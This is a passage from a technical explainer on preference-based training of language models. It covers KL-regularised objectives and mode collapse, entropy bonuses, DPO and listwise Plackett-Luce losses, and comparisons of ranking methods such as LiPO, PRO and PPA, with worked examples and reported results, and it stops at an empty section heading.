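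To see whether real reference policies are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models. The reference policy's odds between the two responses were usually extreme, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect the cause is length, since a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. This makes the evidence for collapse weaker than it looks, because the same opinion can be worded in many ways and its probability is the sum over all of them. Extreme odds between two exact texts therefore need not mean extreme odds between two opinions.

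A small $\beta$ can suppress minority preferences even when the reference policy is uniform. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the odds in its favor are four to one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's odds of producing that response rather than the other are $4^{10}$, or about a million, to one.

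Researchers disagree about what causes mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second view for small $\beta$, because weakening the penalty concentrates the policy further on the best response. However, strengthening the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference policy, whose response probabilities may be nothing like the judge's preferences.

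If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the best policy as under the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. For example, if two solutions to a mathematics problem are both correct and the reference policy gives one of them 100 times as often as the other, so does the best policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with equal rewards or a small $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the objective tends to concentrate on one kind of answer. To prevent this, they make small changes to the rewards so that the best policy gives high probability to all the good kinds.

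### An entropy bonus in place of the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term $R$ that would make the matching policy optimal when training maximises the average of $r(x,y) + R(\pi(y \mid x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability $\pi_i$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the total at one, gives

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \lambda = 0$$

At the matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. The two terms that contain $R$ are the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so this derivative must equal $-\log \pi$ plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

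$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't affect which policy is best, because each adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The objective is therefore expected reward plus entropy, with a coefficient of 1 on the entropy. In the example, the best policy has probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 whatever the reference policy was.

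Without a reference policy, though, nothing keeps the responses readable. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are under a language model. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the huge number of meaningless texts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion texts of only two tokens. Even if each had a reward 10 points below that of one sensible response, their combined worth would be more than 46,000 times that response's worth.

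Their practical version therefore uses the entropy bonus only for responses whose probability under the reference policy is above some threshold, and the standard penalty for the rest. This version matches preferences exactly among the responses above the threshold. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A response of a hundred tokens would almost never have a probability that high, so the team presumably applied the thresholds to single tokens. The guarantee for whole responses does not directly apply to single tokens.

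To measure the mismatch, the team sampled two responses to each test prompt and computed the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's probabilities for the two. For Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, the average fell from 2.23 with standard training to 1.57 with the new method at a threshold of 0.3, so most of the mismatch remained. For comparison, the divergence is about 2.2 if the policy gives one of the responses a probability of 99% and the reward model gives it 10%, and about 1.5 if the reward model gives it 20%.

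The headline figures for OPT-1.3B, 1.16 and 0.68, come from a setting that divides the learned rewards by 0.1, which makes the target ten times as sharp as the fitted preferences. Without this division, the best result was a fall from 1.17 to 0.89.

The Llama model's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, perhaps because every extra token can add to an entropy bonus. Its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have concentrated the policy on responses that were already likely under the reference policy.

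Slocum and colleagues take a less drastic approach. The KL penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a cost for responses that the reference policy finds unlikely, and they give the two parts separate coefficients, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Standard training uses $\alpha = \beta$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the entropy objective of Xiao and colleagues. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between its standard value and 1. Response quality fell as $\alpha$ approached 1.

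### Returning the best response

Many developers don't want a policy that matches the judge. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a language model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Zhu and colleagues likewise evaluate a reward by the greedy policy it produces, which always gives the highest-scoring response. By this standard, the first row of the table is a poor result, because the policy tells one in seven readers who ask why the sky is blue only that it always has been blue.

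A policy that matches the judge also earns less reward than it could. In the example, always giving A earns 1.386, while the matching policy earns 0.990 on average and the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ earns 1.188. Pitis proves that reducing the entropy coefficient of an entropy-regularised policy never lowers the expected return, and notes that the argument extends to other convex penalties, which include the KL penalty. The proof assumes that the reward is correct. When the reward is fitted, a small $\beta$ also gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in the reward.

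Which aim makes sense depends on why judges disagree. If they misread an answer or lose concentration, reproducing the spread of their judgements reproduces their mistakes, and a small $\beta$ works rather like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such mistakes are one reason quality fell at large $\alpha$, since their training data had a disagreement rate of 37%, much of it probably noise. If people have different tastes, the minority's choice isn't a mistake. We can't tell from pooled rankings alone which explanation is right, and the same problem arises with populations of mixed preferences. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer, so the two camps disagree less than their examples suggest.

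Variety can also help when there is one correct answer and the policy may try several times. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one method and 40% use another, but only the second works. A policy that matches these proportions would have a 99% chance of trying the second method at least once in ten attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the chance would be only about 16%.

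### Deriving the policy from axioms

So far the softmax policy has come from a chosen objective. Pitis instead derives it from conditions on how an agent should choose among actions. Each action has a value $q$, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. When a response is a single action, as in the example, $q$ is the reward.

One condition is a strengthened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two actions may depend only on the difference between their values. Another is that better actions must have higher probability. Let $\psi(d)$ be the odds for a difference of $d$. Since the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times those of B over C,

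$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials. The probabilities are therefore proportional to $e^{q/\beta}$ for some positive $\beta$. (Pitis writes $\beta$ for the inverse of this coefficient.) The argument needs at least three actions, because with two there is no such chain of comparisons and many other rules would work. Pairwise comparisons in RLHF therefore don't force the exponential form.

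Pitis also derives the entropy bonus, which seems to conflict with expected utility theory, where a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, with nothing extra for randomness. Pitis applies this rule to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own choices, on the premise that having options is worth something. The probability of choosing an action must then depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were no longer available.

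Together with the other conditions, this condition makes the value of a set of options equal to $\beta \log \sum e^{q/\beta}$. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the set of three responses has value $\log 7 \approx 1.95$, which is the expected reward of 0.99 plus the entropy of 0.96. Removing A lowers the value to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The loss of 0.85 equals $-\log(1 - 4/7)$, so it determines A's probability. Pitis calls this last condition a strong assumption that much of the result depends on, and accepts that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable.

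Independence of irrelevant alternatives is reasonable for an agent whose actions are distinct, because an engineer can then add or remove actions without readjusting the odds between the others. It is unreasonable when some actions are near-copies. Pitis imagines eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability and the distinct response only 9%. To test whether the axiom holds, an engineer can pick two actions and check whether the odds between them change when other actions are added or removed.

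These axioms lead to a policy with an entropy bonus and no reference policy. To include a reference policy, Pitis suggests a generalised axiom in which the odds that come from the values are multiplied by the reference odds.

### Learning a reward from an expert's behaviour

The same formula can run in the other direction, from behaviour to reward. Inverse reinforcement learning observes an expert and infers which reward the expert is pursuing. In its maximum-entropy form, which dates from 2008, the expert is assumed to choose a whole trajectory $\tau$, meaning a sequence of states and actions, with probability

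$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{r(\tau')}}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and the sum covers every trajectory from the same starting state. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is a Plackett-Luce choice, and treat RLHF and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in one framework. Both fit the reward by maximum likelihood. In RLHF the judge chooses among a few responses on a screen, while the expert's choice is a first choice among everything the expert could have done. The formula assumes that each action has a certain outcome, which is true of writing text, where choosing a token simply adds it to the response.

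An example answer written by a contractor is such a trajectory. If the reward can be any function of the response, fitting it to the contractors' answers maximises the same likelihood as ordinary imitation training. The inferred reward is then the log-probability that the imitating policy gives the response, up to a constant for each prompt. Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation when the reward has a simpler form, such as a weighted sum of features, that can carry over to situations the expert never faced.

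As with judges, the inferred scale depends on how consistent the expert is. Suppose an expert gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048, as in the second row of the table. Fitting the model with $\beta = 1$ gives rewards of 2.77, 1.39 and 0, twice the original ones. A policy trained on these rewards at $\beta = 1$ with an entropy bonus would reproduce the expert's behaviour, but the rewards would overstate how much better A is.

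The denominator is also much harder to compute than in a ranking of nine responses, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. The 2008 method avoids listing them by calculating the expected number of visits to each state under the model. Zhu and colleagues' statistical guarantee still worsens in proportion to the number of possible trajectories. They suggest that splitting each observed choice into pairs, each with the expert's trajectory beating one alternative, could improve the guarantee.

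## Training a policy directly on ranked responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model from the usual pipeline. A developer expresses the reward in terms of its optimal policy, substitutes that expression into the formula for the judge's choices, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on pairs in 2023. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a loss for whole rankings under the Plackett-Luce model but didn't test it. In their experiment on film reviews, they sampled four responses to each prompt but split them into six pairs.

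### Writing the ranking in terms of the policy

The formula for the best policy, solved for the reward, is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, but the Plackett-Luce model doesn't need it. Substituting the expression into the choice at stage $k$ of a ranking gives

$$\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}} = \frac{Z(x)^{\beta}\,\big(\pi^*(y_k \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} Z(x)^{\beta}\,\big(\pi^*(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

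and $Z(x)^{\beta}$ cancels. This is the shift symmetry again, since $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt.

What remains is a score for each response that a program can compute:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy in training. Rafailov and colleagues call this score the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy gives the response more often than the reference policy does, and negative when it gives it less often. Writing $s_k$ for the score of the response in place $k$, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the rankings:

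$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}\right]$$

With two responses this is $-\log \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, the ordinary DPO loss, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) also points out.

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to make a ranking probable. Suppose training has made A, the good explanation of the blue sky, 1.5 times as likely as under the reference policy, left B's probability unchanged, and halved C's. With $\beta = 1$, the three worths are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the ranking ABC has probability 0.333. With $\beta = 0.1$, the worths are 1.04, 1 and 0.93, and the probability is 0.181, barely above the 1/6 it had before training.

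### What a ranking does to each response

Each step of training changes the log-probabilities of the ranked responses. The ranking pushes the log-probability of the response in place $m$ by

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_m \mid x)} = \beta\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}\right)$$

This is the gradient from fitting a reward, multiplied by $\beta$. The table gives the bracketed part for the ranking ABC at the start of training, when every score is zero, and later, when the scores have reached the example's rewards of 1.386, 0.693 and 0.

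| Response | Start of training | At the example's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.667 | +0.429 |
| B | +0.167 | +0.048 |
| C | −0.833 | −0.476 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the pushes in the last column are +0.043, +0.005 and −0.048. They make A more likely and C less likely, with little direct effect on B. As in reward fitting, the pushes are larger when the scores make the ranking unlikely. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting from the pairwise loss could make the model degenerate into unusable text.

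Keeping only the first stage of the product changes how the loss pushes on each response. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, does this with DPO scores, comparing one good response against several bad ones. In the example, this loss would push B down twice as hard as C, only because the policy currently rates B higher. That is reasonable if B and C are both wrong, but not if B is a decent answer that ranked second.

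The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the loss gradient gives every token in a response the same weight. If all three responses open with the same words, the weights on those words add up to zero, and the ranking provides a training signal only from the point where the responses diverge.

The loss also depends only on differences between scores. If the log-probabilities of A, B and C all fall by 5, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to unranked responses. So training can lower the probability of the best response or raise that of a bad one, as long as the scores of better responses rise relative to those of worse ones. Developers therefore often add a second loss that trains the policy to imitate the top response.

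### Which rewards a policy can represent

Writing the reward as a log-ratio of two policies might seem to rule some rewards out. Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues says that it rules out none that matter. Suppose the reference policy gives every response some probability and $\beta$ is positive. Then for any reward function $r$ there is a policy $\pi$ for which

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

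is equivalent to $r$, meaning that the two differ only by a function of the prompt. The proof takes the best policy for $r$ and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward, a shift that changes neither the ranking probabilities nor the best policy.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains only one reward of this form. It is the one for which

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

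which says that the policy's probabilities add up to one. If A, B and C are the only responses, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, the rewards 1.386, 0.693 and 0 become 0.539, −0.154 and −0.847. This fixes the unknown constant by convention, and provides no new evidence about how good the responses are.

The theorem assumes that the policy can be any distribution. It doesn't cover what probabilities a policy trained on a limited set of rankings will give to responses outside that set, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO compares with an explicit reward model on such responses.

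### Leaving out the reference policy

The same substitution works when the objective is expected reward plus an entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels as before. The loss has the same form, with $\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the score of each response.

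Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, extend this idea to control tasks such as moving a robot arm. A judge there compares segments of behaviour, each a series of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. Adding up rewards along a segment can misrepresent the judge. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, a segment that moves towards the goal without arriving earns no more than one that moves away. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that people judge each action by its advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than following the best policy. With an entropy bonus, the advantage of an action is exactly $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The score of a segment $\tau$ is then

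$$S(\tau) = \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later actions less weight. For a ranking of segments, these scores go into the Plackett-Luce formula in place of $s_k$. The result is a well-known loss from representation learning called InfoNCE, in which each segment competes against all those ranked below it.

The substitution depends on the assumption that judges compare advantages. If they compared total rewards instead, and each action had only one possible outcome, the formula would also contain the values of the states where each segment started and ended, which wouldn't cancel because they differ between segments. This problem doesn't arise for responses to the same prompt, because they all start from the same state and nothing follows them.

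Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with simulated judgements. With one comparison for every two segments, and the robot's state as input, it beat the other methods on five of the six. With images as input, training took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a method that learned a reward first. On a fixed set of 5,000 segments, comparing each segment with more of the others improved the results on every task but one. The main experiments used the loss for pairs, so they don't test the ranking loss.

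A developer can also drop the reference policy without deriving the loss from an objective. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called PRO, which puts the policy's average log-probability per token into the Plackett-Luce formula. Averaging keeps long responses from scoring low merely because they have more tokens. The ranking loss doesn't keep the policy near its starting point, so PRO adds a loss for imitating the top response. It also uses a reward model to adjust the scores, so that training pushes responses of similar quality apart less.

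PRO needed at least one of these two additions to work well. Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on rankings of three responses and used a separate reward model to score its responses out of 100. In one setting, PRO scored 58.7 with both additions and 32.3 with neither, which was below the 38.9 that LLaMA-7B scored before this training. Removing only one addition had little effect.

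### Longer rankings in PRO

Song and colleagues started from a public set of dialogues in which people had compared two responses to each prompt. They added a third response from either Alpaca (a small open model) or ChatGPT, and used a reward model to rank the three. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Responses per prompt | Imitating the best response | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.8 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
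| 3, one from Alpaca | 57.7 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| 3, one from ChatGPT | 63.8 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

A ranking of two responses is just a pairwise comparison, so PRO's lead over DPO with two responses must come from other differences between the methods, such as the averaging over tokens and the imitation loss. With three responses, PRO was ahead in one setting and slightly behind in the other.

The third response itself made a much larger difference. Adding one from ChatGPT raised PRO's score by 12.6 points and plain imitation's score by 15, so most of the gain probably came from giving the policy better text to learn from. Song and colleagues also tried keeping only the first stage of the ranking loss, so the order of the second and third responses no longer mattered. PRO's score fell from 58.7 to 58.1 with Alpaca's responses and from 68.0 to 67.8 with ChatGPT's.

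Song and colleagues then extended the rankings to five responses. Adding more responses from ChatGPT kept improving the results, while adding more from Alpaca helped little after the first. In rankings of four responses, adding one from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. They suggest that a wider range of quality helps the policy learn what to avoid.

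### Comparing losses on the same responses

Testing whether the ranking loss itself helps requires training on the same lists with different losses, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) did in *LiPO*. They used ideas from web search, where engineers have long trained programs to rank documents. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and compared every pair with an 11-billion-parameter reward model. Each response's label was its average probability of winning. They trained policies with the Plackett-Luce loss, with DPO on all the pairs, and with several other losses.

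Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is DPO on all pairs with a weight for each pair. If $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$ and $\rho_i$ its current place when the responses are sorted by the policy's scores, the weight is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\rho_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\rho_j)}\right|$$

A pair gets more weight when its labels are far apart and when one of its responses is near the top. In the example, the average chances of winning would give A, B and C labels of 0.66, 0.50 and 0.34, counting each response's chance against itself as a half. If the policy already ranks them in that order, the pair A and B gets about three times as much weight as the pair B and C, and the pair A and C gets eight times as much as B and C.

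The weight of a pair is the amount by which the list's discounted cumulative gain would change if the two responses swapped places. Search engineers use this gain to measure the quality of a ranked list. It is the sum of $\frac{2^{\psi_i} - 1}{\log(1+\rho_i)}$ over all the items.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train the policy directly on this measure, scaled so that a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, swapping B and C lowers the scaled measure to 0.98, and swapping A and B lowers it to 0.94. The measure has no useful gradient because it jumps when two items change places and is flat otherwise, so Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation.

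Zhao and colleagues argue that a likelihood can improve while the order is still wrong. For instance, if the correct order is A, B, C and their scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the average pair loss is 0.662, below the 0.693 for equal scores, even though C scores higher than B. The Plackett-Luce loss is also lower for these scores, at 1.746 compared with 1.792 for equal ones.

Their data had eight responses per prompt from several models, with labels from a reward model. The table shows win rates from both studies, in per cent, according to an AI judge. The responses were compared with a reference text in the earlier study and with the policy before preference training in the later one, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

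| Study | Policy and data | $K$ | All pairs | Plackett-Luce | Weighted pairs | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | T5-large, summaries | 8 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 | – |
| | T5-large, dialogue | 8 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 | – |
| | T5-XXL, summaries | 8 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 | – |
| | T5-XXL, dialogue | 8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 69.8 | – |
| | T5-large, human rankings | 3 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 27.1 | – |
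| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2-0.5B | 8 | 57.2 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| | Mistral-7B | 8 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 59.6 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |

The Plackett-Luce loss is clearly no better than splitting the rankings into pairs. It leads by more than 0.1 points in only two rows, and by less than a point in both. Other ways of using whole lists did even worse. A softmax loss that Liu and colleagues borrowed from search spreads credit over the responses in proportion to their labels. It won only 58.6% of the time on summaries and 28.9% on dialogue.

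People ordered the responses only in the row for human rankings, and a reward model ordered them in the other rows. The test had only 155 prompts, so the gap between pairs and Plackett-Luce corresponds to three prompts.

Weighted pairs beat both unweighted losses in every row, though often by about the margin of error. In the earlier study, human raters choosing among three summaries also favored weighted pairs, picking that summary 40% of the time, the one from plain pairs 19% and the one from Plackett-Luce 16%. In the later study, however, the advantage depended on the judge. Under two reward models, the Llama policy trained on plain pairs beat the one trained on weighted pairs by one to two points.

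PPA has the highest figure in all three of its rows, but its lead over other methods is less certain than it appears. Its responses were about 6% longer than those from plain pairs, and AI judges tend to prefer longer responses. In a test with 20 human raters, PPA won 55% of comparisons with DPO and 54% with weighted pairs. The test had 300 comparisons across three match-ups, and if these were divided evenly, neither result is distinguishable from a tie. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, plain pairs scored 61.6, PPA 60.2 and Plackett-Luce 55.2. PPA also tended to perform worse when Zhao and colleagues made its smooth approximation more exact, so its success may be due as much to the smoothing as to the measure it approximates.

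LIRE (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses the rewards themselves. It computes a single softmax over the policy's scores for all $K$ responses and multiplies each probability by the response's reward. Maximising the total pushes up responses whose reward is above the average under that softmax and pushes down the rest. With the example's scores and rewards, the pushes are +0.226 for A, −0.085 for B and −0.141 for C. This objective keeps shifting probability to the best response, much as reinforcement learning on groups of responses does, whereas a likelihood has a stopping point at which the policy reproduces the judge's disagreement.

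### More responses or a better loss

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of responses. They always kept the best and worst of the eight and drew the others at random. These are win rates for Qwen2-0.5B according to one of the reward models:

| $K$ | All pairs | Plackett-Luce | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.8 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| 6 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

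With two responses, the all-pairs loss and the Plackett-Luce loss are the same formula applied to the same data, so the 0.6-point difference between their results in the first row gives an estimate of the noise. The gap at eight responses is only slightly larger, at 0.8 points. Going from two responses to four made a bigger difference, adding 2.5 points with all pairs and 3.4 with Plackett-Luce.

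The effect was stronger with Mistral-7B. Its average score over four tests was 67.4 when trained on only the best and worst of eight responses, 78.3 when trained on all 28 pairs, and 79.4 when trained with the Plackett-Luce loss. It scored 79.2 when trained to compare the best response with each of the other seven, ignoring their order. So the policy benefited from training on more responses, but the number of comparisons drawn from them made little difference.

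The two-response baseline looks worse than it might because it keeps only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, which exaggerates the differences between responses. A random pair from each prompt would be a fairer comparison. Still, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Most losses improved when the list grew beyond two responses, but only the loss on weighted pairs kept improving steadily up to eight.

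### Captions with a known order

The clearest evidence in favour of the ranking loss comes from video captions. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, started with an accurate caption and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add errors one at a time. Each caption keeps all the errors of the one before, so the order is correct by construction. The wording and length hardly change along the chain, which leaves the policy little to learn from except the errors.

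They trained two small vision-language models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in three ways. DPO used only the top two captions of each chain. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) used the whole chain but treated every caption below the top as equally bad. The third method used the Plackett-Luce loss. Claude then scored the captions that the trained models wrote, from 1 to 10. These are the results on one of the two video collections:

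| Model and measure | DPO, top two | MPO, no order | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionLM, accuracy | 7.57 | 7.57 | 7.67 |
| PerceptionLM, detail | 7.59 | 7.59 | 7.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy | 7.33 | 7.35 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, detail | 7.25 | 7.27 | 7.40 |

MPO and Plackett-Luce were trained on the same captions, so the consistent difference between them, only about a tenth of a point, probably reflects the value of knowing the order. On 100 videos for each comparison, human judges preferred the Plackett-Luce model's captions to MPO's 53% of the time and to DPO's 56% of the time, and neither figure is clearly different from 50%. The figures rose to 60% and 61% when MPO and DPO were trained on ordinary captions with errors instead of chains, but that comparison changes the data as well as the loss.

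The gain also depended on training the part of Qwen2.5-VL that processes images. With that part frozen, the model trained with the ranking loss scored 7.34 for accuracy, practically the same as with DPO. Learning to distinguish captions that differ by one detail seems to require changing how the model processes images.

Blume and colleagues did not compare Plackett-Luce with DPO trained on all the pairs in a chain, the comparison in which Plackett-Luce had shown no advantage before. The closest alternative they tested was a hinge loss, which penalizes a pair only when its scores are in the wrong order. It did slightly worse than Plackett-Luce on most measures. The Plackett-Luce loss needed an added imitation loss in these experiments too, because without one the models lost the ability to write captions.

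### Why the ranking loss adds little

In theory, training on full rankings has only a small advantage over training on pairs. Even if judges follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, splitting rankings of seven to nine equally good responses into pairs wastes only about an eighth of the data. A difference that small would be hard to detect in the studies above.

In most of them the rankings also came from a reward model, which orders the same responses the same way every time. The Plackett-Luce likelihood is efficient because it correctly describes the randomness in a judge's choices, but these rankings have none. Given one fixed ranking per prompt, both it and the pair loss keep widening the gaps between responses. A ranking also discards information that the reward model provides. Liu and colleagues point out that labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same ranking as labels of 0.51, 0.50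 and 0.49, although the second order is little better than a guess. In the caption chains the order is never a guess, which may be why the ranking loss did better there.

Another likely cause is that the Plackett-Luce loss puts a lot of weight on the bottom of the list. It weights every stage equally, including the last, which compares only the two worst responses. At the start of training on a ranking of eight, when all the scores are zero, the gradient pushes the top response's score up by 0.88 and the bottom one's down by 1.72, because the bottom response was available at every stage and lost each time. Splitting the ranking into pairs pushes the two equally hard. A policy that already rarely writes such poor responses gains little from making them rarer, and the weights in LiPO-λ reduce the influence of pairs near the bottom of the list.

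Longer rankings also take more computation to train on, whichever loss the developer uses. A program can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once and store them, but the policy in training has to process all $K$ responses at every pass through the data. For Mistral-7B, a run with two responses per prompt took Zhao and colleagues about three and a half hours, and a run with eight took over twelve. Both runs used the same prompts, so the two-response run did not use the extra nine hours to train on new ones. Blume and colleagues likewise gave every method the same number of training steps, although DPO used only two captions per video in each step and the ranking loss used the whole chain.

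## Ties, partial orders and wrong labels

Training on full rankings requires feedback that ranks every response, but much real feedback does not. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem sorts responses into right and wrong and leaves the right ones tied. Two programs may each pass unit tests that the other fails. Some rankings are also wrong, because the judge misread a response or couldn't separate two that were nearly equal.

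### Adding up the compatible rankings

A partial order is a set of comparisons that leaves some pairs unordered. Under Plackett-Luce, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the full rankings that agree with it. If a check passes A and B and fails C, those rankings are ABC and BAC, and the probability is 0.610, the same as when a judge reports only that C is the worst. If only A passes, the probability is 4/7, A's chance of coming first. If the feedback establishes only that A is better than C, the probability is 4/5, the usual value for that pair.

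When all the responses to a prompt pass, or all fail, every possible ranking is consistent with the labels. The total probability of these rankings is 1 whatever the rewards are, so the prompt has no effect on training.

The gradient of the log-probability is an average of the gradients for the compatible rankings, weighted by each ranking's share of the total probability. ABC makes up 5/8 of the 0.610 and BAC makes up 3/8. The averaged gradient is +0.129 for A, +0.298 for B and −0.426 for C. B's gradient is larger than A's because B is more likely than A to finish below C.

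### Leaving a tie open or breaking it at random

A developer whose code accepts only full rankings might break the tie between A and B by tossing a coin. Write $E$ for the event that both finish above C, and $q$ for the probability, given $E$, that A is above B. The average loss over the two outcomes of the toss is

$$-\tfrac12 \log P(ABC) - \tfrac12 \log P(BAC) = -\log P(E) \;-\; \tfrac12 \log q - \tfrac12 \log(1-q)$$

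The first term on the right is the loss without tie-breaking. The other two form a penalty that is smallest at $q = 1/2$, where A and B have equal worths. Random tie-breaking therefore trains the model to treat tied responses as equally good.

| Feedback | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie left open | +0.129 | +0.298 | −0.426 |
| Coin gives ABC | +0.429 | +0.048 | −0.476 |
| Coin gives BAC | −0.371 | +0.714 | −0.343 |
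| Average of the two tosses | +0.029 | +0.381 | −0.410 |

Breaking a tie with a coin toss pushes A down half the time, even though A passed the check. In a fixed dataset each tie is broken only once, so a large model can memorise the arbitrary order.

Leaving the tie open is better when it reflects only a coarse check, such as one that covers the final answer but not the explanation, or when each response is better in a different respect. But if a judge has compared two responses and found them equally good, the tie is evidence about their rewards, and leaving it open discards that evidence. The developer can instead include both orders with half the weight each, which has the same average effect as breaking the tie with a coin flip, without the noise.

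### An integral in place of a factorial sum

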